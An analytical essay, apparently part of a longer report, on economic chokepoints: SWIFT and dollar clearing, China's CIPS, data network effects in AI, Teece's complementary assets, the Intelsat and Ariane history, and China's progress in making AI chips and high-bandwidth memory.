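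Cooperative ownership and open access protected the banks from a private owner who might overcharge them or shut them out, but not from governments. SWIFT turned down official requests for its records in the 1990s, but after the September 2001 attacks the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The intelligence-sharing bargain that Pelc emphasises helped keep the Treasury's programme going after Europeans objected.

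SWIFT carries payment instructions but does not move money. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Brazilian supplier $1 million. The importer's bank can send the instruction over SWIFT, but the dollars are entries in accounts at American banks. The Turkish bank keeps its dollars at one of these banks, called its correspondent. The correspondent passes $1 million to the Brazilian bank's correspondent, often through a New York clearing system called CHIPS. If the Turkish bank is cut off from SWIFT, it can still send the instruction a slower way. But if no American bank will deal with it, directly or through another bank, it has no ordinary way to pay in dollars. Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip* explains that correspondent banks are central to how the United States enforces its financial sanctions.

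Dollar clearing grew as the dollar replaced sterling as the main international currency during the twentieth century. A currency also has a network effect. An exporter accepts dollars because its suppliers and lenders will accept them, and a company with debts in dollars wants to earn dollars. Most international trade, borrowing and reserves are still in dollars, so banks everywhere have a reason to keep their American accounts.

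Governments first used SWIFT to cut off a country's banks in 2012. United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group founded by prominent American diplomats, had accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee backed penalties against SWIFT, and in March the European Union banned it from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. SWIFT disconnected them, which its chief executive called unprecedented. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks and a key part of the 2015 deal. The EU had also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure on Iran came from losing access to SWIFT.

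Farrell and Newman think that Washington might have struggled to use SWIFT in 2012 if the Europeans had been firmly against it. In 2018, the EU did firmly resist after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. SWIFT still disconnected the main Iranian banks, saying it did so to keep the financial system stable. Dollar clearing probably helps to explain this, because the banks that own SWIFT need dollar accounts and would not want it to defy the United States.

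After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the largest. The ban did not cover Gazprombank, which handled payments for the gas Europe was still buying. The United States also barred Sberbank from holding accounts at American banks and froze the American assets of VTB, the second-largest bank. Russia could fall back at home on a messaging system it had started in 2014, but Russia still needed foreign banks willing to deal with it.

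China's Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is the most developed alternative. It opened in 2015 and both carries payment instructions and settles payments, mostly in yuan. It started with 19 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and 176 indirect participants, which connect through direct ones. By the end of August 2026, it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it, according to *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 经济日报 (Economic Daily).

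CIPS processed 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg calculations reported in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* (2026). Annual growth fell from 43% in 2024 to 3% in 2025. The payments are few and large. FXC Intelligence (2026) counted about 36,000 a day in March 2026, when the average daily value reached a record 920.5 billion yuan before falling to 674 billion. SWIFT carried about 18 million messages a day in 2016. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because one payment can take several messages and not all SWIFT messages are payments.

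The economist Ding Shuang of Standard Chartered told Bloomberg that the number of participants may matter more than the value of payments, because it is important that payments can easily move to CIPS when they need to. CIPS can therefore improve a bank's outside option even if the bank rarely uses it. Banks can join without leaving SWIFT, so they do not all have to move together.

But a payment in yuan also requires a recipient who wants yuan, and China has found it much harder to get the rest of the world to use its currency than to build another payment system. Dariusz Kowalczyk, a strategist at the Spanish bank BBVA, suspects that CIPS has already reached most of the easy markets, along with the Chinese companies strong enough to make foreign partners accept yuan. Many CIPS payments have also relied on SWIFT for their messages, although that dependence falls as more banks join CIPS directly.

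### Chips, models and usage data

AI chips have no direct network effect of this kind. A bank that joins SWIFT becomes reachable by every other member, but when a company rents AI chips, other customers gain nothing directly and may lose, because fewer chips are left for them. The rise in chip rental prices in 2026 was a sign of this crowding-out. A company that loses its cloud provider also keeps its links to customers and suppliers, and it can buy the lost computing time elsewhere if another provider has spare capacity. Indirect effects are stronger, mainly because programmers write more tools for widely used chips, as they have with Nvidia's CUDA software.

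AI models might have a network effect through data. People who use a model produce questions, corrections and ratings. The lab trains on these, the model improves, and the improvement attracts more people, who produce more data. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI systems often improve with use in this way and that the advantage may concentrate the market, but does not measure the effect.

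The strength of such a loop matters more than its existence. Suppose a lab gains 10% more users, and their data improves the model enough to attract another 2%. If each later round is also one-fifth the size of the one before, the lab ends up with 12.5% more users, and the loop has added only 2.5 percentage points. If each round were instead nine-tenths the size of the one before, the same initial gain would double the lab's user base. The rounds must not shrink at all for the loop to keep running until the lab runs out of people to attract.

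The best evidence for a strong loop comes from web search. Farrell and Newman describe how Google used its users' data to improve its services and sell advertising, and they consider its position nearly impregnable. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and found that its larger volume of queries helped it improve its results. Volume helps most with rare searches. If one query in 10 million is about a particular obscure disease, an engine with a billion queries a day receives 100 such queries daily, while an engine with 10 million receives one.

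A language model depends less on having seen the same question before, because it can apply what it learned from other questions. For common tasks, extra data also soon stops helping. If a lab wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer, 10,000 ratings give an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. A million ratings reduce that to a twentieth of a point, but the added precision is unlikely to change the lab's decision. Business customers often forbid suppliers to train on their data, so a lab can't learn from all the use its model gets. Serving more users also takes more chips, which leaves fewer for research when chips are scarce.

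A lab would also have to keep the benefit to itself. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the best capabilities spread quickly, through services that other companies can rent and through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They expect a more lasting advantage from records of what went wrong and how experts corrected it, which make it cheaper to check an AI system's work.

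Catalini and colleagues also expect AI agents to flood platforms with cheap activity, so that only the activity a platform can verify counts. A service that can verify 30% of its 100 million accounts has fewer verified accounts to learn from (30 million) than one that can verify 80% of its 50 million (40 million). The argument is theoretical, and they do not test it on the labs' own data.

So far, the lab with the most users does not seem to be pulling steadily away from the others. Anthropic's revenue jumped in early 2026 even though OpenAI had far more users, which is evidence against a strong loop based on the number of people who chat with a model. It is weaker evidence against a loop in coding, where Anthropic's customers are heavy users and a program's tests show at once whether the model's work succeeded. A lab could learn more from a few thousand software companies than from millions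 of casual conversations, and such a loop would favour whichever lab leads in a particular type of work.

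## Scarce complements: controlling what others need to make their own assets useful

A company can invent a popular product and still lose most of the profit to firms that control something customers need along with it. In 1973 the British company EMI began selling its invention, the CAT scanner, which used X-rays to produce cross-sections of the body, in the United States. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in 1979, the same year that losses led to EMI's takeover by another company.

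In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece uses EMI to explain why inventors often lose the gains from their inventions. EMI's scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was badly placed to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical machines. They could also take the scanner apart and copy its main features, because EMI's patents gave only limited protection. EMI was also hurt by a shrinking market, because from 1977 American hospitals needed government approval for such expensive purchases, but this affected its rivals as well.

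Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning whatever else it takes to make, sell and use the product. An inventor whose product is hard to copy has time to build or buy these assets. If copying is easy and one firm has a monopoly on an asset required for every version of the product, that firm could end up with all the profit, whether the inventor or an imitator wins the market.

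An owner's leverage also depends on whether the asset is generic, specialised or cospecialised. A generic asset, such as ordinary equipment for making running shoes, serves many products, so an inventor can rent it from any of several owners. With a specialised asset, only one side depends on the other. Container shipping needs lorries to carry the containers inland, but a lorry owner can cheaply switch to other loads. Cospecialised assets depend on each other. When Mazda introduced cars with rotary engines, it needed repair shops equipped for them, and that equipment was of little use without Mazda's cars. The owner of a cospecialised asset can threaten to withhold it, but would lose most of its value by doing so.

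### When another satellite adds nothing

In the extreme case, two inputs work only in a fixed ratio. If each satellite needs its own rocket launch, the number of working satellites is min(A, B), the smaller of the number of satellites built, A, and the number of launches, B. With 100 satellites and 10 launches, only 10 satellites work. Building another satellite would not change that number, but another launch would raise it to 11.

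Suppose a working satellite earns $50 million. If there are 100 finished satellites and only 10 launches, satellite owners will bid the price of a launch up to nearly $50 million. If there are 10 satellites and 100 launches, launch companies will compete for customers and the price will fall towards the cost of providing a launch. Launches are equally necessary in both cases, but they are scarce only in the first. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argues that profits go to the owner of whichever asset is the bottleneck, and that the bottleneck can change over time.

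The launcher's power has limits even in the first case. If a satellite's owner could earn $30 million by sending the same traffic through a cable, it would pay no more than $20 million for a launch. Engineers might also make satellites light enough for two to share a rocket, so that 10 launches could carry 20 satellites. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when production requires a fixed ratio of inputs. It is usually higher over ten years than over one, because people have time to redesign things.

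Timing also affects what an owner will pay. If a satellite costs $20 million to build and is worth $50 million in orbit, a company will pay at most $30 million for the launch before building it. Once the company has spent the $20 million, it will pay up to $50 million rather than leave the satellite in a warehouse. A careful company therefore secures its launch before it builds.

Sometimes two monopolists each control a necessary input. Suppose customers buy 12 − P systems when the total price of both inputs is P million dollars per system, and neither input costs anything to supply. A single owner of both would charge $6 million per system, sell six and earn $36 million. Separate owners would each charge $4 million, so customers would pay $8 million per system and buy only four, and the owners would earn $32 million together. Teece doubts that this matters much in practice, because markets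 rarely settle for long enough. But either owner can stop every sale by refusing to supply, which matters if the owners are in different countries.

### Four ways to be scarce

How long a bottleneck lasts depends on why the input is scarce. Some inputs are scarce because few people know how to make them, as in Teece's example of catalysts for petrochemical plants. The catalysts' most important properties come from their physical structure, and a chemist who analyses that structure still can't work out the process that produced it. A plant that breaks its licence may lose its supply of catalyst and have to close. This scarcity ends when a rival hires people who know the process or learns it independently, which may take many failed attempts.

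A shortage of capacity is easier to understand and often quicker to fix. In the mid-1980s, many American computer makers could not get space in the shops that sold to businesses, and one industry participant thought the profit and power were in distribution. But anyone could see how to open another shop. Ending such a shortage takes money, time and confidence that demand will last.

Buyers can't move a natural deposit, so they have to find other deposits, recycle or use another material. High prices and export bans encourage all three, as happened after China withheld rare earths from Japan. However, new mines and refineries can take many years to build.

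Law can make an input scarce even when others have the skill and capacity to supply it. A patent keeps competitors out until it expires, and a government can keep foreign companies out of its market for as long as it likes. Teece thinks that owners can rarely lock up a complementary asset completely without a government's help. A bottleneck that depends on such help can last for decades or end suddenly if the government changes its mind. Many bottlenecks have several causes, including those in AI chip production. The American hold over communications satellites, for example, relied on both rocket technology and a treaty.

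### One satellite system for the world

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. After Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked what America could do to win the space race. His advisers recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in May. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), officials hoped to win over developing countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

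The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they had neither the satellites nor the rockets. *ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)* (Russo, 1994) describes European industry as ten years behind. So the governments negotiated for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 they joined the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia in interim agreements that set up Intelsat. The members would own the satellites jointly, and Comsat would manage them.

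Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. MacAskill and Hadshar put that share at 60.1%, but the annex to the treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gives 61.0%. The annex must be right, because its quotas add up to exactly 100%. The difference matters because founding members had to give up votes as others joined, in proportion to their shares, until the newcomers had 17%. The American share could therefore fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, still a majority, but a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

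A simple majority decided ordinary questions, so the United States could win those votes alone. Decisions on important matters, such as budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so even with their support the United States needed some European votes. But if the members had not agreed within 60 days, the requirement for several of these matters fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them by themselves. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

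MacAskill and Hadshar find that the United States chose to share control before consulting its partners, mainly because a system imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda. It also needed its partners' consent to ground stations on their territory. A satellite over the Atlantic can't carry a call from New York to Paris without a ground station in France. In Teece's terms, the satellites and ground stations were cospecialised, meaning that each depended on the other. Rockets could also carry scientific or military satellites, so communications satellites depended on rockets much more than rockets depended on them.

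The interim agreements committed members to a single global commercial system. American officials took this to mean that other countries should not build competing ones, and in 1965 President Johnson approved a directive limiting American help with foreign communications satellites. A country that wanted to break away from Intelsat would therefore have had trouble launching its own satellite. The agreements got much of their force from this American launch monopoly.

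Intelsat worked well as a service. Its first satellite, Early Bird, began operating in 1965, and by July 1969 the system covered enough of the world to broadcast the Moon landing. The Europeans were less happy with how Intelsat spent its money. Under the treaty, contracts should be shared out in line with members' quotas, but only among bids of similar quality and price, and American firms usually made the best bids. By the early 1970s, the United States was providing 52% of Intelsat's capital and receiving 92% of its spending.

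In return for such favourable terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), took effect in February 1973. It limited any member of the board to 40% of the votes. A proposal could now pass with two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three board members, regardless of those supporters' share of the votes. The United States could still block a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other members to help block the second route. Comsat also had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

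The new treaty kept the aim of a single global system, but members who wanted separate regional ones could pursue them after consulting Intelsat about technical compatibility and any serious economic harm to it. Intelsat's findings were only recommendations. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Then regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat took some of its business in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took most of its telephone calls between fixed points in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant that it had to cut them in poor countries too. Washington also had less reason to support Intelsat after the Cold War, and its members privatised it in 2001.

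### The Symphonie condition

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. Badenoch writes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the two countries first designed the system to compete with Intelsat. They planned to launch it on Europa II, a rocket that the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was developing. ELDO had a poor record, so in 1968 they asked NASA to sell them two launches.

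NASA replied in October that it would launch the satellites if both sides agreed that they were experimental, which ruled out regular commercial traffic. The French and Germans concluded that the United States would never launch a European satellite that competed with Intelsat, and they went back to Europa II.

Washington also tried persuasion. In 1969 NASA's head, Thomas Paine, invited Europe to help build the next generation of American spacecraft. Paine had told President Nixon that this might free European money from a rocket programme that Paine considered obsolescent. The following year American negotiators offered to sell launches for any peaceful purpose, including competition with American companies, if Europe paid at least a tenth of the Space Shuttle's projected $10 billion cost. That share would have cost Europe about as much as developing its own launcher, and it couldn't afford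 both.

The two sides also argued over what would count as Intelsat's approval. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that it would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat found against the satellite. The Europeans took this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to object. In February 1971, under pressure from Comsat and the American aerospace industry, the department said that two-thirds would have to approve. Intelsat had 77 members, so Europe would have needed 52 votes in favour, whereas under its own reading it would have needed only 26 members not to object. Later that year Washington stopped linking launches to the Shuttle but still required two-thirds approval.

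Europa II exploded soon after take-off in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled the rocket in April 1973. France and West Germany had to turn to NASA again, and in June 1974 they accepted the American condition that Symphonie remain experimental. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that the programme's managers saw this condition as plain protectionism. American rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. The satellites were advanced for their time and worked for about ten years, and some forty countries used them for experiments.

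### Did the refusal produce Ariane?

On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved the rocket that became Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* attributes the decision to America's refusal to launch the Symphonie satellites without a "draconian non-compete clause". André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency CNES, argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions.

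Europe approved Ariane almost a year before it signed the restrictive launch contract, so the contract can't have caused the decision. The conditions NASA set in 1968 and the long argument over Intelsat could have caused it.

Europe also wanted its own rocket before Symphonie existed. Governments were negotiating over a joint launcher from 1960 and signed the ELDO convention in 1962. In 1966 they decided to upgrade their rocket to reach the orbit used by communications satellites. France was preparing a launch site at Kourou in French Guiana, and much of the technology for Ariane came from earlier French and European rockets. France also had wider reasons for wanting independence. It was building its own nuclear force and withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966.

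West Germany is the strongest evidence against giving the refusal most of the credit. It owned Symphonie jointly with France and faced the same American condition, yet by 1972 its delegates preferred joining the Shuttle programme to building a European launcher. Britain had doubted for years that a European rocket was worth the money. The launcher project nearly failed, as Venditti (2019) shows in *Europeanization of Space*. Ministers met on 12 July 1973 and could not agree, so the Belgian chairman, Charles Hanin, adjourned the meeting and spoke to each delegation in private. Hanin later said it had helped him that NASA wanted a decision by mid-August on Spacelab, the laboratory Europe was to build for the Shuttle.

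The governments agreed on a package of three projects, none of which could go ahead without the other two. France got its launcher, West Germany got Spacelab and Britain got a satellite for communicating with ships. France took on most of the burden, 59.5% by Venditti's figures, compared with 19.6% for West Germany and 2.4% for Britain.

Venditti concludes that American attempts to limit European independence backfired by giving Europe a reason to build Ariane, but treats them as one cause among several. This seems right, since France would probably have wanted a launcher whatever NASA did, and the refusal helped it persuade countries that would rather have bought American rockets. Agreement was so hard to reach that even a modest push may have decided the matter, so Lebeau could be right about the vote even though the plans were older. But Lebeau and ArianeGroup both have reasons to like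 a story in which Europe stood up to an American monopoly.

A 1974 memorandum for Nixon is more persuasive, because its authors had no such reason. It suggested that a more generous launch policy might make Europe less interested in an independent rocket and perhaps lead it to cancel the project. American officials evidently thought their launch policy still affected Europe's willingness to pay for the rocket, even after Europe had approved it.

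### How long replacement took

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, six years and five months after the ministers approved it and eleven years after NASA set its conditions for Symphonie. It flew its first commercial mission in May 1984. Until Ariane was ready, Europe had to keep buying American launches, including one on a Delta rocket in 1978 for its experimental satellite OTS-2. Europe had already spent a decade working on rockets and had a launch site, so a country starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

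The American position therefore gave Washington leverage for more than a decade. Symphonie never carried commercial traffic, and Intelsat faced no European competitor in the 1970s. But the policy later backfired, and by the mid-1990s Ariane had won most of the world's commercial launches. Resentment over Symphonie can't explain all of this success. Kourou is close to the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket extra speed, and Ariane's sellers offered flexible financing. American policy also helped Ariane, because NASA had bet on the Shuttle and let production of its older rockets lapse. The Shuttle was late, and after the Challenger disaster in 1986 the government largely withdrew it from commercial launching.

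A hub's controller can make demands until buyers have built a replacement, and its conduct affects when they start building. Suppose being cut off would cost a buyer 100 a year, and an alternative would cost 400 to build, take six years and then last for twenty. If the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of being cut off in any year, the alternative saves it an expected 10 a year, or 200 over twenty years, and isn't worth building. If a refusal to supply convinces the buyer that the chance is 30%, the expected saving rises to 600, and the buyer starts work. The controller still has leverage for the six years of construction, but would have kept it for longer if it had not frightened the buyer.

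European governments were willing to pay more to reduce this risk. Russo reports that in 1971 they agreed to prefer European rockets if they cost at most 25% more than a foreign launch. If the United States refused to launch a satellite, the governments would pay whatever a European rocket cost.

They have also had to keep paying for the alternative. In the 2010s the American company SpaceX took much of the commercial market with cheaper, partly reusable rockets. Europe retired Ariane 5 in July 2023, a year before Ariane 6 was ready to fly, and in 2024 it launched satellites for its Galileo navigation system on SpaceX rockets.

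## Scarce complements in the making of AI chips

A country that wants to make its own AI chips needs at least five inputs that few can supply: machines that print the circuits, a factory that can use them well, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a way to join the memory to the processor, and design software. The scarcest input limits how many chips it can make. By comparison, Europe lacked only a rocket when it wanted to launch its own communications satellites. China is trying to replace all five chip inputs with its own, and the best test of how hard that is is the progress of Huawei, its leading AI chip designer.

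### Printing the circuits

A chip factory uses light to print patterns onto a silicon wafer, one layer after another. Kwang and Lee explain the two main methods in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, called immersion machines, put a thin layer of water under the lens to focus the light more finely. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps.

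ASML, still the only maker of EUV machines, spent €6 billion and 17 years on research before it could sell them in quantity, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. That is a small sum in AI, where OpenAI alone plans to spend several times as much on compute in 2026. The know-how is harder to get than the money because, as with Teece's petrochemical catalysts, a rival can study the finished product without learning how to make it.

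Chinese engineers have reportedly built an EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older ASML tools (TrendForce, 2025). It had still produced no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China remained far behind ASML that October, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

A Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, has shown an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with 125–150 watts in early versions of one ASML series, which was still too little for mass production. The startup also seems to measure its light at the source, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

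Chinese companies have done better with DUV. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that they began producing their own immersion machines in 2026. But James puts their output at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML, so Chinese chip factories still rely on imported machines. The factories print fine patterns by passing the wafer through the machine several times for each layer, which is slower and causes more defects. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, considers the resulting chips uncomfortably close to the best.

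Saif Khan, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* that if foreign companies stopped selling chipmaking tools to China now, China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Khan's think tank supports such a ban. A projection that far ahead also depends heavily on how fast Chinese toolmakers improve.

### Making processors that work

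TSMC dominates the most advanced contract chip production partly because it has access to EUV machines and partly because it is skilled at using them. The process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030 (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, 2026).

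A factory also has to make chips that work. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman) reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked at one comparable level of technology, against 90% of TSMC's. The share that works, called the yield, falls quickly as chips get larger. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. A factory can therefore be good enough for phone chips but poor at making large AI chips.

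Huawei seems to have designed around this problem by using smaller dies. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but they leave less room for circuits. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which sold Huawei about $500 million of wafers through a shell company before the scheme was discovered.

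### Feeding them data

A processor often sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the two. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and America's Micron control 97% of HBM production, measured in wafers, and that HBM accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. Manufacturers have to thin the dies, run vertical connections through them and align them precisely, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack.

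China's main producer, CXMT, has started making HBM3, a generation South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies would make enough HBM that year for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. In September Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would get enough Chinese HBM for only 240,000 chips with four stacks each. Huawei has to share CXMT's output with other companies, but that explains only a small part of the difference. CXMT's low yield makes the smaller estimate more believable.

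Stockpiles have hidden the shortage. Chinese companies bought about 13 million memory stacks from Samsung before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, more than half of them in the final month. Hirschman called this use of imports the supply effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would give Huawei about two years of supply.

### Packaging and design software

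Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks on a densely wired silicon base. TSMC, which does this for Nvidia, plans to increase its maximum package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages are riskier because one bad connection can ruin everything inside, including expensive memory.

China is stronger in chip packaging than in lithography or memory. Its companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import most of the tools they need. Huawei is building on this with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks one layer of processor circuits on another to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. It is using the technique in phone chips first and plans to bring it to AI chips in 2030.

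Stacking makes the yield problem worse. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks made from untested dies will work. If 12% of large AI dies work, only about 1% of such stacks will. Nvidia is expected to stack its own processors in 2028, using a denser process.

Design software, the fifth input, lets engineers lay out billions of transistors and check the circuit before a factory makes it. It is different from Nvidia's CUDA. The leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens, which is German. Their tools are hard to copy because the suppliers work closely with chip factories to fit the software to each new process. But Huawei has kept releasing new AI chips since the United States restricted its access to American technology in 2019, so design software has evidently held it back less than memory has. That could change when Huawei tries to stack large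 processors, because stacking them will require better design tools.

### How much can Huawei make?

Epoch AI first estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and how many chips that would supply. It then converted the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their computing speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The table shows the calculation with rounded conversion rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
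| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 879,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share reaches only 6%.

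Without foreign HBM or the slower substitute, Huawei would make only the 240,000 chips in the third row. Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 197). Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to have cut the gap in HBM to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's newer chips will have widened the gap in calculation per gigabyte to 9 times. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much compute (11 × 9 = 99). Memory would still be the slightly larger problem, but more of it would help Huawei less than it does now. Huawei could put more processing power beside each gigabyte, but SMIC would then have to make more processors.

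Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. This is compatible with the estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips, which need two dies each, or 3 million in all. A country can have plenty of processors and still be short of the memory to go with them.

The estimate relies on figures for smuggled memory that Epoch AI calls highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The estimate also compares only two companies. This leaves out Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, but it leaves out more on the American side. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei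 is expected to make in the whole year.

Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the compute in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, Rhodium expects the American total in 2030 to be 17 times the Chinese firms' total if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows quickly.

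The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The forecast is for a share of what China buys, so it could come true even if Huawei stays far behind Nvidia. In that case, China would depend less on foreign chips but have much less compute than it wanted.

### Better in use than on paper

The best evidence for Huawei comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models. On 1 December 2026 it released the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which were already handling large-scale user traffic, according to the state-run Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

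DeepSeek also compared the Ascend 950DT with a rival chip that it did not name. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each 950DT earned 118 yuan an hour, about 37% as much as the rival, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that people in the industry generally believe the rival was Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

This is much better than the chip's calculating speed would suggest, which TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts at 17% of a GB200's. When a model writes its answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the Ascend can do this at half the GB200's speed. Calculating speed therefore understates how well Huawei's chips do this kind of work. If every Huawei chip did 2.2 times as well against Nvidia's as its calculating speed implies (37 ÷ 17), Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about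 8% of Nvidia's. That figure is too high, because nearly four-fifths of those Huawei chips have slower memory than the 950DT.

DeepSeek did not publish its costs. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for a comparable Nvidia chip. At those prices, a buyer would pay half as much for a chip that earns 37% as much, which is reasonable for someone who cannot get Nvidia's.

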